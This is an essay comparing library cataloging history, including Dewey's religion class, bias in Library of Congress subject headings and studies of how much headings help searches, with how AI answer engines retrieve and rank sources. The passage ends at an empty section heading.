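# What library classification history teaches about AI systems that choose which sources users see

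## What does a library catalog choose for its readers, and what does an answer engine choose?

A library catalog lists the works a library holds. Each record gives a work's author, title, subject terms and location. An answer engine is an AI system that answers questions in writing, using sources it retrieves and usually citing them. Both cover far more material than any reader could look through, so somebody has to decide in advance what will turn up and under which words. Librarians have been doing this for well over a century and have published most of their rules, while the companies behind answer engines started a few years ago.

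### How a catalog works

A cataloger first works out what a new book is about, then translates that into terms the library has approved. In the training manual *Basic Subject Cataloging Using LCSH*, Robare, El-Hoshy and colleagues (2007) recommend that catalogers check the title, table of contents, preface and index, and keep their own opinions of the book out of the analysis. They also admit that the result will vary with the cataloger's existing knowledge and cultural background.

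The cataloger makes two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is where the work belongs in a classification, a scheme that gives each work one place in an ordered set of subjects, and so one place on the shelf. The cataloger records that place as a call number, the code on the book's spine. The second is which subject headings to attach to the catalog record. These are approved terms that describe what the work is about. A record can have several headings because readers can find it in many ways, while a printed book can stand in only one place.

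Subject headings still leave out some of a work's topics. *Subject Headings Behind the Scenes* (Osborne, 2020), a set of slides from the US Government Publishing Office, says that a topic gets a heading only if it makes up at least 20% of the work, and that the average record has three to five headings. A chapter that fills a tenth of a book therefore gets no heading, however good it is.

The approved terms form a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list with references from unapproved terms to approved ones. The best known is the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), which the US Library of Congress maintains and libraries in many countries use. It held 382,713 headings in 2022, according to *Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH)*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO). Libraries need such a list because titles don't always state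 the subject of a work. Robare and colleagues give the examples *Phantom limb* and *Let's rejoin the human race!*, and nobody could be sure what either is about from the title alone.

A "see" reference takes the reader from a word the library doesn't use to the one it does. In August 2026 the Library of Congress (2026) invited comment on a new heading, "Afrasiyab Site (Uzbekistan)", with references from four other names, including "Afrosiëb" and "Gorodishche Afrasiab", so that readers who know the place only by one of those names can still find it. A "see also" reference connects headings that are both in use. Under "Information science", LCSH lists the broader term "Communication", the related term "Library science" and several narrower terms, such as "Information retrieval". Since 1988 the printed list has marked "see" references with USE, and broader, related and narrower terms with BT,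 RT and NT. The links, like the headings, are judgments. ISKO cites two researchers who think library science is part of information science and shouldn't be listed as merely a related term.

Catalogers also build longer headings out of shorter ones. *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings* (Miller, 2026) gives the example of "Art, Renaissance", which can become "Art, Renaissance--Italy" and then "Art, Renaissance--Italy--Florence". The manual of rules for which pieces can follow others is about 1,600 pages long, and catalogers still settle gray areas by judgment.

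A term gets onto the list through literary warrant, the principle that published works on a subject justify a heading or class for it. The English librarian E. Wyndham Hulme introduced the idea in 1911, and *Literary warrant (and other kinds of warrant)* reproduces his example from chemistry. Chemists already had a good classification in the periodic system, but nobody had yet published a monograph on the chemistry of iron or of gold, so Hulme saw no use in arranging books by element.

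Catalogers still work this way. Osborne describes how those at the Government Publishing Office propose a heading when a concept first appears in a work they are cataloging, which is how "Robocalls" and "COVID-19 (Disease)" entered LCSH. The Library of Congress' *Subject Cataloging Manual* (2007) says that the wording should follow current literature on the topic. The editors of LCSH also consider readers' needs, but a subject can't get a heading until someone has written about it.

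### One book, three possible shelves

*Women of the Depression* (Blackwelder, 1984) is a history of women in San Antonio, Texas, from 1929 to 1939. A university librarian writing in The Conversation asks whether the book belongs with women's history, the Depression, or the history of Texas. Any of these would be reasonable, and in a large library they may be shelved far apart.

The library of Texas A&M University, whose press published Blackwelder's book, gives it the call number HQ1439.S2 B42 1984, in the part of the scheme for women. All four of the library's copies have that number, including the one in its special collection on Texas. The library could have put the book under economics at HB3717, with Cotner's *Texas cities and the great depression* (1973), or under Texas at F391, with Beane's *Texas thirties* (1963). A student who browses around either of those numbers will not come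 across Blackwelder's book.

The headings make up for much of this. The New York Public Library's record for Blackwelder's book has six. One is for the Depression, one is for race relations in San Antonio, and four are for the economic conditions of women there: women in general, working class women, Mexican American women and African American women. The terms "Texas", "Mexican American" and "African American" don't appear in the book's title, so a reader who finds it by searching for them can do so because a cataloger added them. Blackwelder also covers a third community, the city's Anglo women, who have no heading of their own and come under "Women", an LCSH practice that critics have attacked. In New York the headings matter more than the call number, because the library keeps its copy offsite, where readers can't find it by browsing the shelves.

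They don't repair everything. *Rise of the Mexican American middle class* (Garcia, 1991) covers the same city from 1929 to 1941. Its New York record has three headings, and none exactly matches any of Blackwelder's six, so a reader who clicks on a heading in one record can miss the other book. A different vocabulary would group Blackwelder with different books. EconBiz, a German economics catalog, files it under women's work and women's unemployment, and unemployment doesn't appear in the New York headings.

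### Answer engines and retrieval

In a 2023 interview about building ChatGPT into the search engine Bing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Bing an "answer engine". Sundin (2025) quotes him in *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation* as a sign of the change from supplying links to supplying replies. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that accompany its search results, had more than 2.5 billion users by May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), though that count includes people who use the app for things other than looking something up.

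These systems rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them. According to Sundin, the system turns the question into search terms, runs the search, and summarizes the top-ranked pages. A page that ranks too low never reaches the model, so its content can't inform the answer unless the model learned the same thing in training.

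### The choices side by side

Most of the decisions pair off. The last two rows of the table are the ones with no close counterpart in a catalog.

| Choice | Library catalog | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to find | Librarians acquire some works, and the catalog lists those | The operator indexes part of the web, and the search covers only that index |
| What things are called | Catalogers give each work approved headings, with "see" references from other words | Software rewrites the user's question into search terms |
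| What stands next to what, or comes first | A call number fixes one place on the shelf for every reader | A ranking orders the documents afresh for each query |
| Where to look next | "See also" references to broader, narrower and related headings | Suggested questions or themes |
| Writing the answer | **No close counterpart** | The model composes a reply from the retrieved documents |
| Refusing to answer | **No close counterpart** | A content filter, a classifier that looks for unsafe material, blocks the query or the reply |

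The two choices in the first pair are similar. Someone who relies on an answer engine won't see a page outside its index, just as someone who relies on a library won't see a book it never bought.

Catalogers assign approved subject headings to each book once, and readers have to find those terms, with some help from cross-references. An answer engine leaves the documents as they are and rewrites the reader's question. This is convenient, and people seem to have noticed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that queries in AI Mode, the company's conversational search, are about three times longer than traditional ones, as reported by Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. But a reader whose catalog search went wrong can look up the headings to see why, since the Library of Congress (2026) publishes the whole list free, now in its 47th edition. Users of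 an answer engine often can't see the rewritten question. Kong (2026), in *When Search Starts Answering*, an opinion piece about AI tools in library search, points out that users may not know how such a tool translated their question, which materials it left out or how it ranked the rest.

Shelf order and ranking share an important constraint, which is limited space. A book gets one place on the shelf, and an answer draws on a handful of sources, so giving one item prominence makes others less prominent. Shelf order lasts longer than a ranking. Visitors to the HQ shelves at Texas A&M will find the same books side by side next week, and can complain about the arrangement, but a ranking is made for one query, and the next person may get a different one.

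The two rows without a match are writing the answer and refusing to give one. A catalog record only describes a book and gives its location. Writing the answer has a precedent at the reference desk, where librarians answer direct questions. Refusal is harder to match. Libraries withhold books by declining to buy them or by keeping them behind the desk, but they make that decision about the book. A content filter acts on the question or on a reply already written, and a catalog doesn't screen what readers type into it.

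### Documents and direct answers

Information scientists distinguished between the two services long before language models existed. In a 1961 monograph on retrieval that Sundin takes as a reference point, Brian Vickery separated information about documents from information recorded in documents. If someone asks how high Mount Everest is, the first kind of reply would direct them to page 900 of volume 8 of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and the second would give the height. Vickery limited the problem of retrieval to the first kind of reply, and library and information science mostly developed around that kind.

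Sundin's article gives the height of Everest in this example as 9,002 feet. The mountain is a little over 29,000 feet high, so presumably a digit was dropped. Anyone who knows mountains will notice the error at once, but someone who needed to ask probably won't. A reader with the page reference can check the figure and consider whether the *Britannica* is usually right about such things.

Sundin explains the difficulty using Patrick Wilson's 1983 book *Second-hand Knowledge*. Wilson based a text's authority on its author, its publication history, and whether its content seems plausible given what the reader already knows. Without the first two, readers have only plausibility to go on, and non-experts are badly placed to judge it.

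Search engines were already moving toward direct answers before RAG. Google added panels of facts in 2012 and extracts from web pages above its results in 2016. In Sundin's account, RAG goes further because the system evaluates the sources as well as finding them. An answer with links leaves the reader better off than an answer with none, but Sundin expects many users to find the summary sufficient and never open the links. This is plausible, but Sundin assumes it and has no measurements to support it.

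Even a reader who opens the cited sources sees only what the system retrieved. Someone who wants to know how Mexican American women in San Antonio got through the Depression could search a catalog for "Mexican American" and "San Antonio" and would find both Blackwelder's book and Garcia's. The titles alone, one about women and caste and the other about a rising middle class, suggest that the two might disagree. An answer engine that had retrieved only Garcia's book could produce a fluent paragraph with an accurate citation, and only someone who already knew about Blackwelder's would notice that anything was missing.

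## How did classifications and subject headings come to favor some readers over others?

The cataloger who left Blackwelder's Anglo women under plain "Women" was following a practice that comes from a list many people built over many decades. They mostly used rules that sound sensible: assign more numbers to subjects with more books, use the word most readers would use, and create a heading only after somebody has published on the subject. Each of these rules favored some readers over others, and a few headings were insulting regardless of the rules.

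### Seven divisions for Christianity

Melvil Dewey devised the Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC), which first appeared in 1876. It divides knowledge into ten main classes, numbered 000 to 900, each with ten divisions. The 200s are for religion. OCLC (2024), the library cooperative that owns the scheme, showed catalogers the 1876 divisions next to today's, along with an optional arrangement that libraries can use instead.

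| Number | 1876 | Standard today | Optional arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Theology | Religion | No change |
| 210 | Natural theology | Philosophy and theory of religion | No change |
| 220 | Bible | The Bible | Religions of East, South and Southeast Asian origin |
| 230 | Doctrinal theology | Christianity | Religions of African, Native American and Australian origin |
| 240 | Practical and devotional | Christian practice and observance | Bible |
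| 250 | Homiletical and pastoral | Christian pastoral practice and religious orders | Judaism, Christianity |
| 260 | Institutions and missions | Christian organizations, social work and worship | Christian moral and devotional theology |
| 270 | Ecclesiastical history | History of Christianity | Christian social and ecclesiastical theology |
| 280 | Christian sects | Christian denominations | Islam |
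| 290 | Non-Christian religions | Other religions | Islam, modern spiritual movements, Wicca |

In both the 1876 Dewey Decimal Classification and today's standard version, the seven divisions from 220 to 280 are Christian, although the Bible is also partly Jewish scripture. All other religions share one division. *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* notes that Christianity has the 70 whole numbers from 220 to 289, while the rest share 292 to 299. In KMWorld's *Free Dewey!*, David Weinberger counts 88 of 100 numbers as Christian, which is possible only if he includes almost every number below 220. Even by the lower count, the allocation is badly uneven, since Hinduism and Buddhism both have to fit inside 294 while at least four Christian numbers (237, 244, 245 and 288) are unused in Moody Bible Institute's *200-299 (Religion) Dewey Decimal Guide*.

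A crowded division makes a book's call number longer and harder to remember on the way to the shelf, though the book can still be found. *Taoism for Dummies*, for example, is at 299.514 in the standard version and at 221.1 in the optional one. Someone browsing for books on Islam also has to pass seven divisions of Christianity to reach a group whose 1876 name identified its religions only as non-Christian.

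Weinberger, drawing on the historian Wayne Wiegand, traces the layout to Dewey's undergraduate education at a small orthodox college, where people assumed that Christianity was the highest expression of truth. Another, more practical explanation is that American libraries of the time owned far more books on Christianity than on any other religion, and a shelving scheme needs more numbers for subjects with more books. That is a fair defense of the numbers in 1876, but a poor one for keeping them in a scheme that libraries now use worldwide.

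The religion class hardly changed until the 21st edition, according to *Religions in the Dewey classification*. That edition, published in 1996, began what OCLC (2003) described as a two-edition plan to reduce Christian bias, and the 22nd edition completed it. The editors moved general topics in religion from 291 to 201–209, so that a book on ritual in many religions was no longer shelved among books on non-Christian religions. They also expanded the numbers for religions of African, North American native and South American native origin, but kept them in the 299s and left the seven Christian divisions in place.

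The optional arrangement goes much further. OCLC developed it with Ia McIlwaine, a former editor of the related Universal Decimal Classification, and it orders religions by region and age, as OCLC's *200 Religion Class* explains. Not counting the numbers for the Bible, Christianity shrinks from 60 whole numbers to 28, and Islam grows from one to 18.

The presentation to catalogers listed inertia, literary warrant and "editor brain" among the reasons the standard version has survived. Weinberger stressed that every library would have to relabel its books and fix its records. In 2019, five staff members at the public library in Lawrence, Kansas, moved about 2,500 books, audiobooks and DVDs to the optional numbers in a week. A research library with a large theology collection would have a much harder time, but for a town library the work looks like a weak excuse for keeping the standard version.

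### The reader the list-makers had in mind

A list of subject headings can have only one approved name for each subject, so catalogers have to choose among synonyms. David Haykin, the first chief of the Library of Congress' Subject Cataloging Division, gave a principle for choosing in his 1951 guide to subject headings: "the reader is the focus in all cataloging principles and practice". This meant using the word that most readers would think of and relying on cross-references to help everyone else.

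Haykin imagined a library fitting its headings to the people it served. Joan Marshall argued in *LC labeling*, written shortly after Sanford Berman published his 1971 attack on the headings, that this principle had put a majority viewpoint into the list. Libraries use a shared list because it's cheaper than writing their own headings, but the makers of that list can't know who all the readers are, so they have to imagine one. Marshall concluded from the headings that this imagined reader was white, Christian (often Protestant), male and heterosexual. She added that librarians promise to represent all points of view in their collections, and that they break this promise when their catalog repeats the majority's prejudices.

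Her point about shared lists is hard to refute. The point about bias needs a limit, because most headings that use the majority's word, such as "Cancer," do no harm. Problems arise when a heading names a group of people, because members of that group are readers too and may call themselves something else.

Haykin's principle may also deserve less of the blame than it has received. A contemporary review of his guide, *Subject Headings*, complained that the Library of Congress didn't follow its own principles consistently, and Haykin admitted that many of them described what was desirable rather than what the library had achieved. One of Marshall's examples suggests the same inconsistency. Most American librarians were women, yet the list had a heading for "Women as librarians" and none for "Men as librarians". A cataloger who went by the majority would have treated men as the special case.

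Headings of this kind were common. The list had "Jews as scientists" but no "Christians as scientists", because a book on Christian scientists could go under plain "Scientists". It also had "Women as consumers" and "Homosexuals as consumers", where "as" made it sound as though these people were only playing a role. The list singled out Jews, Negroes and Catholics as criminals too. When Berman objected, an official at the Library of Congress replied that "Crime and criminals", subdivided by place, covered everyone else. Marshall didn't accept this, and she was right. The headings aren't equivalent, because "Jewish criminals" groups people by religion or ancestry and "Crime and criminals--Israel" groups them by country.

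A separate heading for women can still be useful. Without one, someone studying the history of women in libraries would have to search through everything filed under "Librarians". The mistakes were treating men as needing no heading of their own and using the word "as" in "Women as librarians", since "Women librarians" would lead to the same books.

### Bad names and bad links

Some subject headings were accusations against a group of people. "Yellow peril" was a slogan about the supposed threat from East Asia, and "Jewish question" treated the presence of Jews as a problem for others to solve. Readers had to use these phrases to look up the books filed under them. The Library of Congress deleted both headings in the 1980s, according to the cataloger Tina Gross in Perspectives on History (2022).

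The links between headings could be just as biased as their names. Mia Tignor's *Critical Cataloging* includes "Gipsies xx Rogues and vagabonds" among the entries that Berman attacked. In the notation of the time, "xx" meant that readers who looked up "Rogues and vagabonds" would find a "see also" reference to "Gipsies." Such a link is harder to notice than a biased name, because a reader who goes straight to "Gipsies" never sees it.

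The Library of Congress's standard defense of its names was that it took them from experts. In 1971 Thomas Yen-Ran Yeh proposed replacing "massacre" with "incident" in the part of its classification that covers American Indians. Eugene Frosio, its principal subject cataloger, refused, saying that events take the names that authorities in the field give them, and cited the 1967 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Marshall compared how the library named two events. It called the killings by Indians at Natchez in 1729 a massacre. The subject heading for Wounded Knee, where the US cavalry did the killing, was "Wounded Knee Creek, Battle of, 1890", even though the library's classification called it a massacre. The library had evidently found authorities for both words, so someone had chosen between them.

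### Whose books count?

Literary warrant, which bases headings on published works, raises the same question about authorities. It keeps catalogers from inventing headings that nobody will use, but it also carries publishers' gaps and habits into the catalog.

Marshall's example is "Mammies", a heading that the Library of Congress established in 1967 for material on Black women under slavery. She blames the many reprints that publishers sold to the new Black studies programs, and concludes that catalogers took the word from those old books instead of consulting young Black women who were writing at the time. Her explanation is an inference, and the dates fit it poorly, since colleges mostly founded such programs from 1968 on. But the rule that headings must follow the literature would tend to produce old headings when most of the literature is old.

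In *A Dialogue on the Subject Catalogue* (Perreault and Berman, 1984), two librarians who agreed on very little both criticized literary warrant, the practice of basing subject categories on what has been published. Berman complained that ageism had no heading because the Library of Congress made headings only for topics that filled entire books. New ideas tend to appear first in articles and pamphlets, so they can go without a heading for years. Perreault thought that catalogers who followed warrant paid too much attention to the present. His example came from Berman's own library, which in 1973 reassigned an old Dewey number from celibacy to transvestism. Perreault asked where the library would put *The New Celibacy*, a book published in 1980. Berman replied that it was under "other variant sexual relations", and Perreault reasonably objected that this was no good for browsing.

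Black writers' books existed, so gaps in publishing can't explain why readers had trouble finding them. In *African American Print Culture*, an interview published by the African American Intellectual History Society, the scholar Laura Helton says that most libraries from the 1920s through the 1940s used only two Dewey numbers for works on Black subjects: 326, for slavery, and 325.26, for the "Negro Question", which came under colonies and migration. Dorothy Porter, a librarian at Howard University, recalled that many white libraries put even a book of poems by James Weldon Johnson under one of these numbers, according to a Perspectives on History article on her work. A reader browsing the poetry shelves in those libraries wouldn't have found it.

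Porter wrote her own numbers, without permission from Dewey's editors. She built on earlier work by four women on the library's staff, Lula V. Allen, Edith Brown, Lula E. Conner and Rosa C. Hershaw, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Remembering the Howard University Librarian Who Decolonized the Way Books Were Catalogued*. Dewey had grouped everything on "the Negro" together, but Porter created many subcategories, which let readers search thousands of items by topic, according to AAIHS's *Dorothy Porter, Archives, and the Preservation of Black Studies*. Also in the 1930s, Porter, Catherine Latimer at the New York Public Library's 135th Street branch and Frances Lydia Yocom at Fisk University developed local subject headings to replace those of the Library of Congress.

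Their work shows that warrant depends on which collection a cataloger looks at. Howard's collection gave ample warrant for dozens of classes whose absence a cataloger elsewhere might never have noticed. Their work also shows the limit of a local solution. Around that time, other libraries were giving up their own lists because keeping them current was too much work, and their readers got no benefit from Porter's numbers.

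### Berman's 225 changes

According to Tignor's *Prejudices and Antipathies Published*, Berman's book *Prejudices and Antipathies* proposed 225 changes to LCSH, the shared list of subject headings, all of them concerning people. Berman gave reasons for the changes and suggested remedies, such as a new name or deletion. He thought "Jewish question" could not be repaired and wrote that it "richly merits deletion".

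The book's form mattered as much as its indignation, because it gave catalogers a list of headings and replacements to work through. An institution can easily regret a general charge of prejudice and then ignore it. The Library of Congress eventually made many of the changes, but Berman didn't wait for it. As head of cataloging at the Hennepin County Library in Minnesota from 1973 to 1999, Berman ran a separate system of headings based on LCSH, and other libraries could buy copies of the file.

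Marshall supported the campaign but doubted that it could fix the real problem, which she thought was the philosophy behind the list. The classification scholar Hope Olson later developed this idea in *The Power to Name* (2002), arguing that whoever names a subject in a catalog also decides how other people can ask for it. The founders of American cataloging believed that a catalog needed a single language for everyone. Charles Cutter, who wrote its most influential rules, justified his choices by the habits of "the public", as if there were only one. In a catalog built on that assumption, people who differ from the assumed norm appear as exceptions or not at all. Correcting a heading doesn't change this, because someone still chooses the one right word. Olson would rather expose the system's limits and make room in it for other vocabularies.

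Olson's argument explains a good deal that ill will can't. Dewey hired seven women at the Columbia University library, which was radical at the time, and admitted women to his library school. He could still design a religion class around the assumptions of his college because he thought he was describing the structure of knowledge. The argument is less helpful on what to do next. Without a preferred term, books on one subject are scattered under several terms, which makes them harder for every reader to find. Someone has to name subjects, but libraries can share that power, publish their reasons, and hear appeals.

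Other critics go further and worry that correcting headings hides the ideology on which the list was built, a view Tignor attributes to Adler and Drabinski. Their concern about the catalog's history is reasonable, but the historical value of a heading like "Mammies" did not help a student who had to look under it in 1970.

### Perreault's objections

Perreault, a librarian at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, reviewed Berman's later book, *The Joy of Cataloging* (1981). Berman's reply began with "Pedantic jargon. Baseless accusations." The exchange went on for three rounds, and the editor joked about opening the last replies with a fire extinguisher close by. Despite the abuse, it is one of the better arguments about subject headings.

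Perreault's main complaint was that Berman fixed headings one at a time without a general rule. Berman wanted to replace "American literature--Jewish authors" with "Jewish-American literature", and Perreault asked whether there would then have to be a "Catholic-American literature". Berman answered that the new heading matched "Afro-American literature" and "Chicano literature", which Hennepin already used, and that Catholics are a religious group, not an ethnic one. That is a rule, though an imprecise one, since being Jewish can also be a matter of religion. Perreault was right that a catalog needs to be predictable, but he admitted that LCSH was not very systematic even before Berman's changes.

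Perreault and Berman disagreed more seriously over offense. Perreault held that a heading should indicate the relevant documents, and that this matters more, even to the people it names, than whether they like the name. Perreault, a Catholic, was amused rather than offended that the British Museum's catalog listed the church as "Rome, Church of". Berman replied that the aim was accuracy, not avoiding offense. A group's own name is the accurate one, Berman argued, and the Library of Congress had itself adopted the principle of using it.

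Perreault's comparison is weak because an odd name for a powerful church is very different from "Mammies". He also assumed that readers would find the heading. People tend to search first for the name they use themselves, so a fair name is often the easiest for members of the group to find.

Most American readers in the 1980s would have looked for "Eskimos", and Berman accepted that "Inuit" would be harder for them to find. He chose it anyway, on the principle that fairness should take priority over ease of finding when the two conflict. A "see" reference from the old name would add only one step for those readers, which seems reasonable. Perreault had a better objection, that "Inuit" isn't accurate. The Eskimo peoples of Siberia and southwestern Alaska speak Yupik, a different language, so the heading gave them another people's name, which Berman's own principle should have ruled out.

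Perreault also asked whose offense catalogers should try to prevent, whose first search they should try to satisfy, and how often they should change headings to do it. Perreault noticed that Berman answered only the last question ("Whenever the opportunity arises"). This omission is the weakest part of Berman's case, because a group may not agree on its name, and some groups choose names that others dispute. Berman was content to class the Unification Church as Christian because it says it is. Perreault asked whether a newly founded "High Kabbalistic Fellowship of the Torah" would then count as a Jewish sect. Berman thought that catalogers had no business judging theology. That is sensible, but it means that using the names groups choose for themselves settles some disputes without examining them.

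Berman had a stronger argument about cross-references. LCSH had a "see also" reference from anarchism to terrorism, and Perreault defended it because some anarchists have used terrorism, whether or not other anarchists like that. Berman pointed out that people have also used terrorism on behalf of Christianity, liberalism, capitalism and much else. By Perreault's reasoning, all of those would need the same reference. Giving it to anarchism alone singles out anarchists as linked to terrorism, and the catalog's logic doesn't require that.

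Neither of them tested which headings readers found easier to use. Berman cited a 1979 study at Hennepin of whether people understood the catalog's abbreviations, but he cited no similar study of subject headings. The dispute was partly about readers' behavior, yet it went on without much evidence of how readers behaved.

### What happens to the old words?

Berman wanted the Library of Congress to cancel the heading "Yellow peril" and not keep it even as a "see" reference. Perreault thought this treated history as if it meant nothing, and suggested that others on the left might prefer to keep such headings as relics, with dates attached. In *Contra Berman*, Durusau (2010) accepted Berman's changes for current use but objected to deleting the old headings, arguing that this lets people forget their old prejudices and pick new victims.

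Deleting an old term also makes older literature harder to find, because books and newspapers from 1905 use the words of 1905. Gross gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a search of digitized sources for "World War I" together with "post-traumatic stress disorder" will fail because nobody at the time used either phrase. A subject heading solves this by connecting the current term to older books. A reader who finds an old phrase in an old newspaper needs to get from that phrase to the current term, and a "see" reference provides that link.

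The objection is sound for a name like "Gipsies", but it is easy to answer. The Library of Congress now uses "Romanies", and Berman was wrong to rule out references from old names, because readers see such a reference only if they look up the old word. It shouldn't offend anybody who wasn't already using or studying the term.

"Yellow peril" is harder because it is a subject as well as a name. A history of the panic over Asian immigration is about the yellow peril, in a way that no book about Romanies is about rogues and vagabonds. If catalogers remove the heading without replacing it with an equally specific one, the history ends up under a broader heading, among books that have little to do with it. Perreault's dated heading would be better here.

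Either solution requires revising old records. If a library uses a new heading for new books and leaves the old ones alone, a reader who searches under one name finds only some of the books on the subject and has no reason to suspect there are more. Berman opposed replacing LCSH altogether partly because such split files would ruin a catalog.

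## How much does a catalog change what readers find?

Since the dispute between Berman and Perreault, researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence about how headings affect searches. Most of it compares the same catalog with and without headings, so it shows how much a search depends on words that catalogers add, but not whether "Inuit" works better than "Eskimos".

### Readers gave up on the subject index

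Early online catalogs had a separate index for subject headings, and readers had to type a heading exactly, starting from its first word. Gross and Taylor (2005), in *What Have We Got to Lose?*, retell an example from the researcher Brendan Wyly. A reader searches the subject index for "Canoeing" and finds nothing. A keyword search of titles then turns up a book with the subject heading "Canoes and canoeing", which the reader can use to search the subject index again.

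Many readers evidently didn't search by subject. Larson (1991), in *The decline of subject searching*, analyzed about 15.3 million searches of a large university's catalog over six years and found that use of the subject index fell steadily while keyword searches of titles rose. At another university, Villén-Rueda, Senso and de Moya-Anegón (2007), in *The Use of OPAC in a Large Academic Library*, found that only 14% of queries specified a subject. People still wanted books on subjects, as Gross and Taylor point out, but they knew too little about the official vocabulary to search with it.

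Someone in at least one academic library suggested deleting subject headings from the catalog to save space. By then, keyword searches in most catalogs covered the whole record, including the headings. A reader who had never knowingly used a heading might still depend on one because a search could match it, and nobody knew how often that happened.

### Counting the missing records

Gross and Taylor took a week's log of keyword searches from Winthrop University, removed the repeats and picked every tenth search, which gave them 227. They ran these in the University of Pittsburgh's catalog, which had more than three million titles, and counted only English-language material. They dropped 32 searches that found nothing and nine that found more than the 10,000 records the catalog could display, which left 186.

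For each search, they counted the records in which at least one of the reader's words appeared only in a subject heading. The search would miss those records if the library deleted its headings. "Metal sculpture", for example, found 19 records. Twelve had both words outside the subject headings, such as in the title or the author's name, so the search would lose the other seven, or 36.8%. For long lists, they checked 50 records and projected from those.

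The average loss was 35.9%, but according to the study's appendix, eight searches would have lost every record and 27 would have lost none. A search for "businesswomen" would have kept two of its 173 records. Several of the searches that would have lost nothing were for a particular person or book, such as "arnold lobel" and "screwtape letters", for which a heading adds little.

One of the eight searches was "dwellings remodeling". Few people would call their house a dwelling, but LCSH uses that term, and whoever typed this had probably picked it up from the library. All 25 records came up because of it. Another reader typed "afro american actors", and nine of the ten results came up because of headings. A search that only matches words in the record works much better for readers who use the catalogers' term than for those who use a different one.

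Counting only English-language books lowered the figure. Without the headings, a search for "literature brazil" would lose 33.2% of its English-language results but 56.7% of its results in all languages, because the headings often supply the English words in the records of foreign-language books.

### Two ways to average

Suppose a search for "urban gardens" finds 100 records. In 72 of them, both words appear outside the headings, such as in the title or a note. In the other 28, at least one word appears only in a heading, so without headings the search would lose 28% of its results.

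Suppose a search for "rooftop beekeeping" finds four records and would lose three of them, or 75%, without headings. Averaging that with the 28% loss from the earlier search gives 51.5% per search. Pooling the records from both searches gives a loss of 31 out of 104, or 29.8%, because pooling counts every record equally and so gives more weight to searches with long lists of results. The average per search better reflects what happens to readers, but a few extreme searches can raise it. Comparing it with the median helps show when they have.

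In Gross and Taylor's study the two methods nearly agree. Pooling everything gives a loss of 36,319 records out of 102,580, or 35.4%.

### Do tables of contents make headings unnecessary?

Pittsburgh later began adding tables of contents to its records, which gave keyword searches many more words to match. Some of the new matches were irrelevant. A search for "morning after pill", which had found nothing before, now found a book of essays that included "Good Morning Spamerica" and "A Pill for What Haunts You".

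Gross and Taylor repeated their study with Daniel Joudrey in 2015, after the library had added tables of contents and summaries. The average loss was 27% across all languages, according to *Computer-assisted Indexing Complements Manual Selection of Subject Terms for Metadata*. For English alone it was 24.8%, nearly a third below the original 35.9%, which people usually compare with the all-language figure.

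In *The Search Value Added by Professional Indexing to a Bibliographic Database*, Hider (2018) applied the method to the Australian Education Index, which has more than 200,000 entries and includes abstracts. Hider ran each of 63 queries with and without the professional indexers' subject terms.

| Study | Searches | Average loss per search | Median loss | Loss over all results pooled | Searches losing half or more |
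|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Taylor, English only | 186 | 35.9% | 30.2% | 35.4% | About 1 in 3 |
| Gross, Taylor and Joudrey, all languages | 191 | 27.0% | 17.6% | 27.7% | 1 in 5 |
| Hider, education index | 63 | 27.0% | 23.3% | 25.8% | 1 in 7 |

The two averages of 27.0% match partly by coincidence. Hider removed searches for known authors and articles, while Gross and Taylor kept them, and the medians differ noticeably. Still, abstracts clearly don't make the subject terms redundant. Strader, in *Author-Assigned Keywords versus Library of Congress Subject Headings*, compared the headings of 285 doctoral theses at Ohio State University with their abstracts and found no match for 31% of the headings.

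All of these figures count results, useful or not. Gross and Taylor thought the lost records would be more relevant than the rest, but they didn't test this. It is plausible, because a cataloger had judged each book to be about the subject. *Reindexing a Research Repository from the Ground up* describes a project that did measure relevance. After its staff reindexed an Australian government library of teaching resources, a search found 37.1% of the relevant items on average, up from 25.1%.

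### What if the reader searches again?

The biggest problem with these studies is that they treat each search as the reader's only one. Someone who misses a book under one word may find it under another, which would make headings matter less. But a reader who notices a useful heading in one record can follow it to a dozen other records, so headings could also matter more.

Hider tried to find out by giving 20 topics to a research assistant experienced in education and reference work. She first searched a version of the index without subject terms, not knowing they were missing. She could run as many searches as she liked for up to an hour per topic. Hider then restored the terms and asked her to look for more. She found 742 articles in the first round and another 153 in the second.

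Averaging each topic's loss gives about 18% for repeated searching and about 29% for single searches on the same 20 topics. Hider puts the average loss for repeated searching at 28.6%, almost the same as for single searches, and suggests that repeated searching may make little difference. Hider got that figure by converting the average increase per topic, 40.1%, into a loss, which gives far too much weight to topics with very large increases. For sexual assault on campus, for example, the assistant found one article and then three more, which is an increase of 300% but a loss of 75%.

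Searching again seems to help, and may recover more than a third of what a single search would miss. The comparison is rough, because the assistant kept only articles she thought relevant. She also knew in the second round that the database had improved, and Hider acknowledges that she may have tried harder.

Hider, Mitchell and Parkes used a stronger design in *Measuring the value of professional indexing*. They took 48 topics from real requests to a research library and hired four searchers, who worked in two pairs. For each topic, they randomly gave one member of a pair the full database and the other a version without subject terms, and set no time limit. Searchers found 82% more articles with the full database (95% confidence interval 48% to 124%), or about 45% fewer without the subject terms. Independent experts rated samples of the articles and found no significant difference in relevance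 between the two versions.

The results varied widely between searchers. One averaged 20.8 articles without the subject terms and 21.8 with them, while another averaged 9.5 without them and 31.8 with them. On school report cards, one searcher found eight articles without the terms and another found 14 with them, but only one article was on both lists.

The 45% is probably too high an estimate for headings alone. The full database also let searchers browse its thesaurus, and the searcher who gained the most also spent the most extra time. Two of the three authors work for the organization that produces the index. But even the low end of their interval is a loss of about a third, which is a lot for someone trying to find everything on a subject. Hider and colleagues say more research is needed on how much headings help a student who wants three decent articles.

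### From the shelf to the loan desk

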